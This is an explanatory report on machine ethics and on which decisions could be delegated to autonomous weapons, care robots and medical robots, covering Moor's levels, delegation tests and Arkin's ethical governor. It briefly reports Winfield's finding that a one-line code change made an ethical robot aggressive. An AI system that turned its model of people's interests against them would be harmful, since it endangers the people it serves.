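# Which moral decisions could be delegated to weapons, care robots and medical robots

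## What machine ethics is and the three kinds of robot it is asked to govern

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can give machines moral standards to act on, and whether they should. It is also called artificial morality, computational ethics or robot ethics, and it combines computer science with moral philosophy. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguish it from the older field of computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers rather than what the machines themselves do. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, draws a similar contrast with nuclear power. Philosophers have long weighed its dangers and benefits, but nobody treats a reactor as making moral decisions.

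This report considers three kinds of robot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A care robot helps, reminds, monitors or keeps company with someone who needs care, usually an older person. A medical robot carries out or helps with diagnosis, surgery or treatment. For each kind, someone has to judge which decisions to delegate, meaning which ones the robot may make in a particular case without a person deciding.

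### How a reminder to drink becomes a moral choice

A care robot might look after an older woman at home who drinks too little water. It brings her water, counts the glasses and reminds her when she has gone too long without one. Reminders every ten minutes would keep her hydrated but make her home unpleasant to live in, while two a day would leave her in peace but might put her in hospital during a heatwave. When she answers "later", she may not be thirsty, may have guests or may be tired of the machine, and the robot then has to repeat itself or drop the subject, and perhaps tell her daughter. Her health, her say over her own day, her privacy and her daughter's worry call for different responses. Even a perfect measurement of her fluid balance would not settle how much pestering is justified to get her to drink.

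A human carer makes this judgement afresh each time, mostly without noticing. The robot has to make it because no operator is standing by, which is all "autonomy" means in this field. Misselhorn defines it as operating independently of external intervention, as a robotic vacuum cleaner does, and separates it from Kant's sense, in which an autonomous being sets its own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* adds that this technical autonomy comes in degrees and is always relative to some human control. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) points out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, so a robot that stays silent whenever values conflict is putting the woman's wish to be left in peace ahead of her kidney health.

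In simple products, the designer makes the moral decision and the robot only carries it out. A Yale Scientific article written with the help of the ethicist Wendell Wallach gives the example of a patient who refuses medication. The designers of a limited care robot can foresee the refusal and program the response directly. If a robot follows a fixed timer, its designer has likewise made the moral decision once for every customer.

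The reply becomes weaker as the number of situations grows. Misselhorn compares such machines to a chess program, which plays far better than the people who wrote it, so they cannot have chosen its individual moves. Allen and colleagues add that hundreds of people in different companies build the components of one machine, and possibly no single person or group understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Misselhorn grants that her point is about what the programmers can know, since the software still determines the move. The chess comparison therefore shows that designers cannot foresee particular choices, but not that they bear no responsibility for them. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, draws the practical consequence that a machine likely to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate needs its own method for evaluating courses of action.

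### What counts as an artificial moral agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorts machines into four levels, and most of the literature starts from his list. At the weakest level, a machine is an *ethical impact agent* if its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Examples are a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is near and a cash machine that checks the balance and caps the daily withdrawal. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.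 A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

The drinking reminder can belong to any of the first three levels. A kitchen timer that happens to get the woman to drink is an ethical impact agent. A robot with a hard limit of one reminder an hour and an alarm after a day without fluids is an implicit ethical agent, because somebody thought about her peace and safety and fixed the answer in advance. An explicit ethical agent would represent the heat, her refusal and her wish for privacy as reasons for or against speaking, and its answer might well change from one day to the next.

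In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues offer a sharper test, which is whether one can find normative premises directly in the machine's programming or reasoning. This works well for written rules but less well for a network trained on the choices of good carers, which might respond to all the right features of a situation without containing any identifiable premise. Tolmeijer and colleagues also object that Moor never defines "agent", which leaves it unclear whether an autopilot is one, so they use the term "ethical machines" instead. They found 48, including designs described in enough detail to be built.

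In their book *Moral Machines*, Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen place machines along two dimensions rather than on a ladder. Autonomy is what a machine can do by itself, and ethical sensitivity is which morally relevant inputs it can take into account. A hammer has neither. When both are low, the machine has what Wallach and Allen call *operational morality*, meaning that the moral significance of what it does lies entirely with the people who design and use it. As both increase, designers can no longer specify every possible action in advance, and the machine needs *functional morality*, a capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges. The review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises this standard for being low enough that artificial moral agents remain possible. A machine can meet it without being conscious, by monitoring and regulating its behaviour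 in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect.

Two dimensions are useful because a machine can have more power without more ethical sensitivity, or the reverse. A computer program that trains doctors in obtaining informed consent is sensitive to ethical detail but has no power to act. An autopilot has a great deal of power and almost no ethical sensitivity. The autopilot's combination is the worrying one, and Moor's scale has no separate level for it.

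An artificial moral agent is a machine that represents morally relevant facts and bases its actions partly on them, but is not morally responsible for what it does. This is roughly Moor's explicit level, which most authors in the field aim for.

### Why the explicit level, and why nobody blames the robot

Moor's own reason is partly strategic. He thinks full ethical agents are too ambitious a goal, at least for now, and implicit ones too modest as machines take on more. He also denies that the features machines lack matter for this purpose. A chess program is not conscious, but it plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he sees no reason why some ethical decisions should be different.

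The analogy with chess is limited because chess has an agreed criterion of success, whereas engineers, as Allen and colleagues observe, have no clear task specification for moral behaviour. Moor thought the most serious objection was that computers, as of 2009, lacked common-sense knowledge, but that such robots might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. Allen and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether a computer could ever have a mind, but they set that dispute aside and define the engineering task as getting machines to act *as if* they were moral agents.

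Not everyone accepts even this. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, lists several sceptics and remarks that it is not always clear whether they reject only full moral agents or the limited, functional kind as well. Part of the disagreement is over what "moral agent" means. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite the philosopher Kenneth Himma's definition, which requires a moral agent to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do and understand moral rules. Himma ties all three to consciousness. By that definition no present robot is a moral agent, and Moor, who reserves those features for his fourth level, would hardly disagree that present robots lack them.

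There is much less dispute about responsibility. Misselhorn argues that machines without consciousness, free will and intentionality do not meet the conditions for it, and she calls agency without responsibility the central mark of AI systems. Moor would hold a robot causally responsible at most, and would respond to bad conduct by repairing or reprogramming it. Allen and colleagues compare such a machine to a toaster that catches fire, which cannot be blamed although its designers may be at fault. They add that a complex machine's blamelessness does not protect the people it might harm, so the machine has to take account of harmful consequences and select its actions accordingly. Machine ethics is needed to meet this requirement. The machine's blamelessness also leaves open who is responsible for the harm, and where no person can fairly be held responsible, philosophers speak of a responsibility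 gap.

### Three ways to give a machine moral standards

*Artificial morality* (2005) divided the methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

A top-down design starts from stated principles, such as utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative or a list of professional duties, and the program derives from them what to do in each case. People can read the rules and check the machine against them, but broad principles are often too abstract to decide a specific case. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns which responses are acceptable from examples, rewards or simulated evolution rather than from written principles. It can combine many kinds of input and pick up distinctions no one had formulated, but designers find it hard to steer the machine towards an ethical goal and to explain its behaviour afterwards. A hybrid design fixes a framework of values in advance and lets the machine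 adapt it to the setting through learning. This could provide some of the advantages of both, but it requires very different kinds of software to work together.

Under a top-down rule, the robot might remind her to drink after two hours without a drink, unless she has refused in the last thirty minutes. A bottom-up robot would vary its timing and learn from her reactions. But if the designer rewards the robot for reminders that she accepts, it may learn to speak only when she is already reaching for the glass. A hybrid could learn the timing while keeping a fixed minimum daily intake and a fixed ban on contacting the daughter without permission.

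Authors still disagree about which method to prefer. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* favours stated rules where ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. Stenseke, in a thesis at Lund University, argues for building moral machines bottom-up, with close attention to the human practices they will be part of. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one robot can face questions suited to each approach. Whether to call for help when the woman is lying unconscious on the floor is uncontroversial, while how much nagging she will put up with depends on her household's habits.

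### Enemy, client, patient

The moral standards a machine needs depend on whom it acts upon. An autonomous weapon acts on enemies and on civilians who happen to be near them, and neither group has consented. The weapon exists to do harm, and moral standards can only limit that harm to people whom the law of war permits soldiers to attack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose project Misselhorn describes, set out to build an ethics module that would hold weapons to this limit, and he expected it to save civilian lives.

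A care robot acts on a client in order to help her. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes robots that support carers, for instance in lifting, robots that let people do things for themselves, such as eating with a robotic arm, and robots that give company, like the robot seal Paro. The client has usually agreed to have the robot, or her family has agreed for her. That consent is general and open-ended. Someone who welcomed a robot has not thereby accepted every reminder it later gives, and the typical wrong in this sector is help that the person does not want.

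The person affected by a medical robot is a patient, who normally gives more formal and specific consent, agreeing to one procedure after a doctor explains it. But a patient under anaesthetic cannot change that decision while the robot is working, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask for consent. The purpose is again to help, although surgery has to cut the body to do so. Patients may also compete for scarce treatment, such as a donor organ, which seldom happens in home care.

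The First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Taken literally, it would affect each of the three kinds of robot differently. It would rule out weapons altogether and prevent a surgical robot from making an incision. Moor noticed that it would also make a home robot assistant interfere with its owner's plans whenever they involved some risk. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* therefore presents standards made for one domain, such as the short list of duties already familiar in medical ethics, as more promising than a system that must balance several ethical frameworks at once.

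### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in a machine's decisions by their place in the control loop. With a person *in the loop*, the machine proposes and the person decides each case, as when an operator approves every target. With a person *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene, as when an operator monitors an attack and can abort it. With people *out of the loop*, nobody can decide or intervene, because no one is watching or events move too fast. Everyone is also out of the loop after the launch of a weapon that cannot be recalled. The terms also apply to a surgeon with a stop control, or to a nurse who receives a message that a woman has not drunk anything and decides whether to go and see her.

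Only the first arrangement, with a person in the loop, avoids delegation, and it may not do so in practice if the person approves whatever appears on the screen. A person on the loop can also have less control than it seems. Misselhorn doubts that anyone can stay attentive for long periods and then intervene within seconds. Leaving people out of the loop is more serious for some tasks than others, since an unsupervised attack may kill someone, while an unsupervised reminder causes only brief irritation. The machine's competence is also not the only consideration in deciding how much it should do alone. Moor imagines a robot that is quite able to choose a person's next meal, though she would still rather choose it herself.

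The three terms describe how people supervise a machine, so the same machine can fall under different terms at different times. The reminder robot has a human on the loop in the afternoon, when a carer follows it on a tablet and can silence it. At three in the morning, when the carer is asleep, the same software runs with humans out of the loop.

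## Listing a robot's decisions and the tests for delegating each

In carrying out a task, a robot usually senses its surroundings, predicts the outcome of each possible action, weighs those outcomes against one another, acts, and at some point stops. People can leave any one of these parts entirely to the machine while closely supervising the others, so a proposal to "delegate surgery" or "delegate targeting" is too broad to judge.

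Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* quotes the US Navy's list of what the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, does by itself: search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment. Searching, detecting and tracking are sensing. Evaluation is mostly predicting whether the object threatens the ship. Engaging is acting, and kill assessment checks whether the target is destroyed, which bears on when to stop. The list includes no valuing; the people who designed the gun and switched it on had already decided that protecting the crew justifies shooting down whatever approaches in a certain way.

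Corti, a program that listens in on emergency phone calls, compares the caller's breathing and speech with patterns linked to heart attacks and shows the result to the operator, who decides what to do. In surgery, after a surgeon has decided when and how to close a wound, a robot might find the wound's edges, predict how much tension they will bear and place the stitch.

The decision to stop a user is easy to overlook. Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). An impatient user can take over the steering, but if she is about to hit someone, the chair locks her out and drives itself again. Whoever sets the distance at which this happens is weighing her freedom against other people's safety.

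### Nine decisions

Five facts about a decision bear on whether to delegate it to a robot. The first is whether the people it affects include whoever chose to use the robot. The second is whether they consented to this particular act, to the robot in general, or to nothing. The third is whether a mistake would be easy to undo or final, and the fourth is whether there is time to call a person. The fifth is whether someone can check afterwards if the decision was right, because otherwise nobody can correct the machine. The table gives the answers for a typical case of each decision.

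| Decision | Who is affected | Consent | Reversible? | Time available | Can people check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept an incoming missile | The crew; anyone under the debris; an aircraft's passengers, if the system mistakes it for a missile | Crew: implied by service. Others: none | No | Seconds | Mostly: a hit, a miss or a wrong target soon becomes known |
| Strike a vehicle that fits a target profile inside a set area | Occupants and bystanders | None | No | Seconds to hours | Partly: wreckage may not show who was inside |
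| Strike a person | That person and bystanders | None | No | Seconds to hours | Partly: a body may not show whether the person was fighting or surrendering |
| Remind someone to take medicine | The client | General, to having the robot | Mostly: annoyance passes | Minutes to hours | Yes for the dose, less so for the annoyance |
| Alert relatives or a doctor against the person's wish | The client and those who get the message | Refused | No: nobody can unlearn the news | Minutes in an emergency, otherwise hours or days | Partly: the need for help may become clear, lost trust may not |
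| Physically stop someone leaving home | The client; sometimes people outside | Refused, perhaps by someone unable to judge the danger | The door can open again, but an injury or a fright remains | Seconds to minutes | Poorly: nobody learns what would have happened outside |
| Place a suture | The patient | Specific, before the operation | Usually: a surgeon can redo it, at some cost to the tissue | Seconds to minutes | Yes: at once by inspection, later by healing |
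| Choose who gets the last intensive-care bed | Every patient who needs it, and their families | None to being passed over | Rarely | Minutes to hours | Poorly: nobody sees how the other patient would have fared in the bed |
| Choose treatment for a patient who cannot speak | The patient and the family | None now, perhaps an earlier statement | Depends on the treatment; withholding it may be final | Minutes to weeks | Health: often. What the patient would have wanted: seldom |

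Whether a robot is used in war, care or medicine is a poor guide to which of its decisions could be delegated. Intercepting a missile has more in common with placing a suture than with striking a person, because both are quick, narrow tasks whose success people can see. Deciding who gets an intensive-care bed shares its worst features with striking a person, since both can cause an irreversible loss to someone who never agreed to it.

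The time available for a decision depends partly on how people have arranged the task. An armed drone that circles an area for an hour leaves time to call an operator, unless a commander has sent it out of radio range. A shortage of time is a good reason to delegate a decision only when nobody could reasonably have arranged for more.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that nobody has yet given a good reason to delegate value judgments to a machine. They point out that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without being given a moral role. This is their reply to machine ethicists, who often call moral reasoning in robots inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe and reliable, but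 nobody asks it to reason about ethics. They also give the example of Corti, which works on life-and-death emergency calls while the operator keeps the decision.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins treat the argument from harm in the same way. Engineers put sensors in lift doors and guards on lawnmowers, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres; none of these machines needs morals. If a machine is too complex to predict, people can restrict where it works. DeepMind's AlphaGo makes moves its designers cannot foresee, which is harmless because it only plays the board game Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, while research continues. Misselhorn finds this reasonable as long as the main objections lack good answers, but she points out a loophole. A company could sell a car whose software makes moral choices without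 advertising it as a moral agent, and such software is often a trade secret.

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who have spent years building ethical software for care robots, accept the distinction between being in a situation and having a role in it. But in their reply in Poulsen and colleagues, they say that by "inevitable" they meant that companies are already developing machines that act by themselves in ethically significant ways, so somebody has to supply the ethics. They also deny that ethics is only about preventing harm. A robot minding a small child might rightly push him over, and hurt him a little, to keep him from running in front of a car. Fabio Fossa, another contributor, imagines a patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement, and who decides to stop eating. A robot that kept feeding her might wrong her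 even if it was perfectly safe and didn't hurt her.

Generalising from such examples, Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* would have a machine make the moral judgement when safe design falls short and leaving the judgement to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Safe design falls short when doing nothing lets harm happen. For example, a robot that is safe only in that it will not push you into a river will not pull you out of it. Safe design also falls short when the safety of several people conflicts, as it does for a robot triage nurse with too little medicine, and when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses a drug.

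Most of the argument depends on that proviso. The examples show that ethics involves more than safety, but a human could often do the weighing. Formosa and Ryan's best case is a self-driving car about to crash, where no one has time to step in. Few of the nine decisions are like that. A doctor can usually choose who gets the bed. The missile and the suture leave only seconds, but people can settle what matters in advance, which leaves the machine little to weigh. Stopping someone at the front door is closest to the car case, because there is little time and safety conflicts with freedom. Having a nurse approve each medicine reminder would be inefficient, since she might as well give it herself. The Andersons stress the shortage of carers, which is a real reason to delegate, but it would be a weaker one if there were more carers.

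The designers can also make the value judgments in advance, as with the fixed reminder timer. Alejandro Rosas, writing in the same collection as the Andersons, thinks this is enough for the healthcare robots people could build in 2019. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept such a robot.

The roboticist Alan Winfield, who builds minimally ethical robots as experiments, partly agrees with the critics. In 2019 he thought a moratorium was premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed, but he doubts that using such robots in the real world would be wise. He and a colleague found that changing less than one line of code made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive. A machine that explicitly represents other people's interests can also target those interests, which is a reason against moral agents in particular, beyond the ordinary risk of hacking.

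### Three tests for delegating a decision

Arkin would let a weapon attack by itself once it follows international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, better than human soldiers do and performs its mission at least as well. A robot need not feel fear or anger, and it need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. Arkin states in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that an imperfect machine could still pass this test, because fewer civilians would die. If such machines became possible, he thinks there might even be a moral duty to use them.

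He expects success "not soon and not easily" and only in narrow situations, with robots working alongside soldiers in wars between states. His prototype had run only in simulation. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems* he supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards, but considers a call for an outright ban premature.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that a machine can be morally better than people only if there is a standard of moral truth, and philosophers dispute whether one exists and whether anyone could know it. Arkin largely avoids this objection by taking his standard from law. There is no comparable code for deciding who should get the last intensive-care bed, so outside war his test needs another measure of "better". The test also compares totals, so a weapon might pass it by killing fewer civilians than soldiers do, yet still kill some whom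 any soldier would have recognised and spared.

The Andersons would allow a machine to act alone in a domain only where ethicists agree on the right behaviour in the situations it might face. Where ethicists disagree, they would keep a person in the loop. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, expect agreement in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous machines. *GenEth*, a paper on their software for working out ethical principles, gives as the reason that people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. The software infers a general principle from cases on which ethicists agree, using inductive logic programming, a method of learning explicit rules from examples. The World Economic Forum's *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016)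 adds that letting machines act alone where ethicists disagree could provoke a backlash against every autonomous machine.

Misselhorn draws three guidelines from the objections to artificial moral agents: moral machines should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it, they should not make life-and-death decisions about humans, and humans must always take responsibility in a substantial sense. She does not think an operator takes substantial responsibility just by pressing a button to accept it, because the programmers' algorithms largely determine what the machine then does, and the operator may have no information except what the machine supplies. She admits that nobody has yet worked out what substantial responsibility would require.

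Better engineering can change which decisions pass Arkin's test, and further ethical debate can change which pass the Andersons'. Neither would affect Misselhorn's ban on life-and-death decisions, which is the hardest of the three to evade by argument. But it is unclear which decisions her ban covers. A missile interceptor normally destroys only a missile, yet the decision to fire may determine whether the crew it protects survives.

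### Where the tests disagree

A weapon that searches a set area for vehicles of a certain type could eventually pass Arkin's test, if trials showed that it followed the law better than soldiers given the same mission. It fails Misselhorn's test however well it performs, because there are people in the vehicles. It also fails the Andersons' test for now, because their question is whether the machine should act alone, and ethicists don't agree on that. Formosa and Ryan find a broad, though not universal, consensus on the rules of war, but that consensus doesn't extend to letting a machine apply the rules by itself. They leave open the possibility of a complete ban on robots designed to kill people in war.

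The tests split differently on whether a robot should alert a doctor against someone's wishes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe an older man who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons reply that the robot should withhold the wine and contact his doctor if she has told it to report heavy drinking, which might signal depression or interact with his medicines. Erica Neely, a philosopher in the same collection, thinks a care robot should probably refuse, because he accepted some paternalism along with it, but a robot that merely fetches things should bring the glass. She thinks the harm to health would hardly matter if he were dying. Formosa and Ryan think a robot should usually bring the wine, as a relative would. Since these writers disagree even about the wine, secretly messaging the doctor seems unlikely to pass the Andersons' own test unless he agreed to her instruction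 beforehand.

Arkin proposed his standard only for war. If it were applied to care, it would favour a robot that missed fewer emergencies and raised fewer false alarms than human carers, but those counts leave out the broken confidence. Misselhorn's first guideline is a reason not to send the message, since the man has refused it. She also supports care robots that learn how each user ranks privacy against health, for users who can still make basic decisions about their lives. If the man once told the robot to put his health first and now tells it to keep quiet, it is unclear from her guideline which instruction expresses his autonomy.

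## Weapons: what a machine must judge before it may attack

Under Arkin's test, a weapon could attack by itself once it follows international humanitarian law better than soldiers do. That law imposes three duties in every attack, set out mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. *Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precautions* require attackers to verify their target and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, the law also requires a legal review of each new weapon before anyone uses it, so these duties matter well before a particular attack.

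### What each duty requires a machine to predict

To follow the principle of distinction, a weapon must identify who someone is and what that person is doing. In a war between regular armies, a uniform often settles who someone is. What they are doing matters because the law protects soldiers who are clearly surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) mentions kinds of participation that are hard to see, such as acting as a lookout or calling in mortar fire on a mobile phone, and from the air that caller looks like anyone else with a phone.

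Objects can be just as ambiguous, since soldiers and civilians may depend on the same power station. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) explains that the station is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Even a machine that recognised power stations perfectly would still have to judge whether a particular one met both conditions.

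Proportionality requires a forecast of how many civilians the attack will hurt and how badly. That depends on who is in the building at that hour, whether the walls hold and what is next door. The forecast is hard to make, but it is about physical events, and investigators can sometimes compare it with what happened.

The attacker must also forecast the attack's military value, which has no agreed unit of measurement. A target's value also changes over the course of a campaign. When the Allies advanced into Germany in 1945, they needed at least one major bridge over the Rhine intact, and Wood argues that such an important aim could justify more destructive weapons than usual. A few months earlier, when the armies were still far from the river, fighting for the same bridge would have been worth much less. A weapon's sensors cannot detect that difference, because it depends on the commander's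 plans and on what the enemy does next.

Even with perfect forecasts, someone would have to judge whether eight civilian deaths are excessive for the sake of destroying one command post. This is a value judgement, and the treaty does not specify how many deaths would be excessive for a given target.

To take precautions, an attacker has to predict whether another weapon would do the same job with less harm, whether the offices next door will be empty by evening, and whether ten more minutes of watching would reveal who is in the car. Software can compare many such options quickly, provided that someone has specified which ones are available and included waiting among them.

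Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so a wrong forecast does not by itself make an attack unlawful. This principle is known as the Rendulic Rule, after a case from the trials that followed the Second World War. Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear a wounded man scream, with the pilot of a fast aircraft, who cannot. Legally, the infantryman must take more care. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon with good sensors close to its target would have to meet a higher standard than one with poor sensors far away.

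### Few combatants among many civilians

A classifier is software that sorts sensor data into categories, here "combatant" and "civilian". Its accuracy can be a misleading measure of its safety. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 20 of them combatants, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both groups. It flags 19 of the 20 combatants, but also 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Only 28% of the 68 people flagged are combatants, so a weapon that attacked everyone flagged would mostly attack civilians.

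| Illustrative setting | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 combatants among 1,000 people, 5% error on both groups | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 200 combatants among 1,000 people, 5% error on both groups | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 combatants, 1% error on civilians | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 20 combatants, 0.1% error on civilians | 19 | 1 | 95% |

The share of flagged people who are combatants depends most on how common combatants are and how often the classifier mistakes a civilian for one. It depends much less on how many combatants the classifier misses. Designers can therefore raise the share by requiring stronger evidence before the classifier flags anyone, though more combatants will then go undetected. Adding a second check also helps. If it were also right 95% of the time and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 88%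 of the people flagged by both would be combatants. The share is usually lower because the two checks tend to make some of the same errors. For example, a man carrying a long tool that looks like a rifle will probably be mistaken for an armed man both times.

The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right 95% of the time. But soldiers can often hold their fire until someone acts, shout a warning or ask a colleague who knows the street, and a machine would need some equivalent. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't define doubt as a percentage, but an attacker with a 28% chance of being right has considerable doubt.

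The figures are far better for a missile interceptor, because hardly anything else in the sky moves like an incoming missile. They are worst for a weapon that strikes people in a town. The figures for a weapon that strikes vehicles fall in between, depending on how many tractors and excavators are on the road with the tanks.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build the law of war into a weapon is Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that can block a robot's proposed attack. Arkin named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. *Governing lethal behavior* (Arkin, 2008) explains the reasons for the project, which the US Army Research Office funded. Arkin developed the design in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

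The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It first turns sensor data and mission information into true-or-false statements, for example, that the target is inside the permitted area or that it is close to a hospital. Another is that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the required level of certainty before the mission.

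The program then checks the statements against constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fight. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The governor permits force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. This is stricter than the law, since the robot may not attack even a lawful target unless an order covers it. The prohibitions drawn from the laws of war are kept in a long-term store, and two people must approve any change to them.

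If the proposed attack passes, the program estimates the harm each available weapon would do from each possible position. It discards every option that would break a prohibition and searches for one that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It then looks up the target in a table where people have rated its military necessity from 1 to 5. The table allows no civilian harm at level 1, a low amount at level 2 and a high amount at level 5. If no option stays within the limit, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the operator.

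Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one test, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, with the necessity level at 2, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The program found an option that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

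In the taxi case, someone had made the value judgement in advance by giving the convoy a 2 and deciding what a 2 permits. The program did not work out for itself that the convoy was worth the lives of the people in the taxi. The designers called the values in their table purely hypothetical. The software carries out part of the duty of precautions by searching for the least harmful option. For proportionality, it only looks up a human answer, which goes out of date if the campaign changes while the robot is in the air.

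The governor was one of four parts. The summary reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics* lists the others as a method for designing behaviour within ethical limits from the start, a function modelled on emotion that would adjust the robot after a wrongful act, and a component that advises operators about their responsibility. According to Communications of the ACM, this responsibility advisor lets the operator override the governor. She can stop an attack that it has allowed or order one that it has blocked, in which case the system sends a message to military lawyers for review. The governor's block therefore works as a strong, recorded objection, and a person makes the final decision whenever one is in contact with the robot.

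Arkin told the magazine that he had received little or no feedback from the US Defense Department. In a chapter published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), he still described the governor as a prototype and thought that ethical software might be fit for the battlefield in "a decade or two". By then his group had adapted the governor to a small humanoid robot that uses rules from occupational therapy manuals to step in when the relationship between a person with early Parkinson's disease and their carer begins to go wrong. The chapter also describes work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on underwater vehicles that check their plans against ethical constraints and stay out of forbidden regions, though avoiding a region on a map is much easier than judging whether a person is surrendering.

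In December 2024 DARPA (2024), the US Defense Department's research agency, announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV. The programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a proposed use of autonomy is and how ready a system is for it. Anyone applying Arkin's test would need benchmarks like these to score both machines and soldiers.

### How well soldiers follow the law

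Arkin's case for trying rests largely on how badly people behave in war. His main evidence is a US Army survey of troops in Iraq from August to October 2006. It was the first in its series to examine ethical conduct, according to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, in The Christian Science Monitor, gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines.

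About 10% of the soldiers and Marines surveyed said that they had hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property without need. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. The survey also found that 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

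The link with anger supports Arkin best, since robots don't get angry. He also cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributes this partly to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He expects that designers could avoid this in a robot, and that robots could combine reports from many sensors faster than a crew can. A robot working beside soldiers might also report their violations, and soldiers who knew this might show more restraint.

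The survey is a weak standard for the comparison, though. It records what troops said about themselves and their attitudes in one war, and its 10% figure includes damage to property. It does not measure how often soldiers attacked people they should have spared, which is the rate a machine would have to beat. Arkin's own list of likely causes of war crimes also includes unclear orders and the lack of a clearly defined enemy, and both problems would remain if a robot received the order.

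Some of his evidence even supports the opposite view. In US Army interviews from the Second World War, only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have disputed that figure. But if soldiers are often reluctant to shoot, their reluctance presumably spares civilians as well as enemies, and a robot would not share it.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Sharkey and two others, proposes remote control instead. It already takes soldiers out of danger, which relieves much of the fear that Arkin worries about, and it leaves the decision with a person. If software did become better than people at telling civilians from combatants, it could advise the operator. Arkin would probably answer that distance causes its own problems. He describes the "numbed killing" of pilots who drop bombs from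 the other side of the world, and he points to documented abuses with drones that people were controlling directly. Neither writer has figures comparing a remote operator who gets good advice with a machine acting alone. That comparison matters more for delegation than one between a machine and a frightened soldier in a street.

### Whether the law of targeting can be written as code

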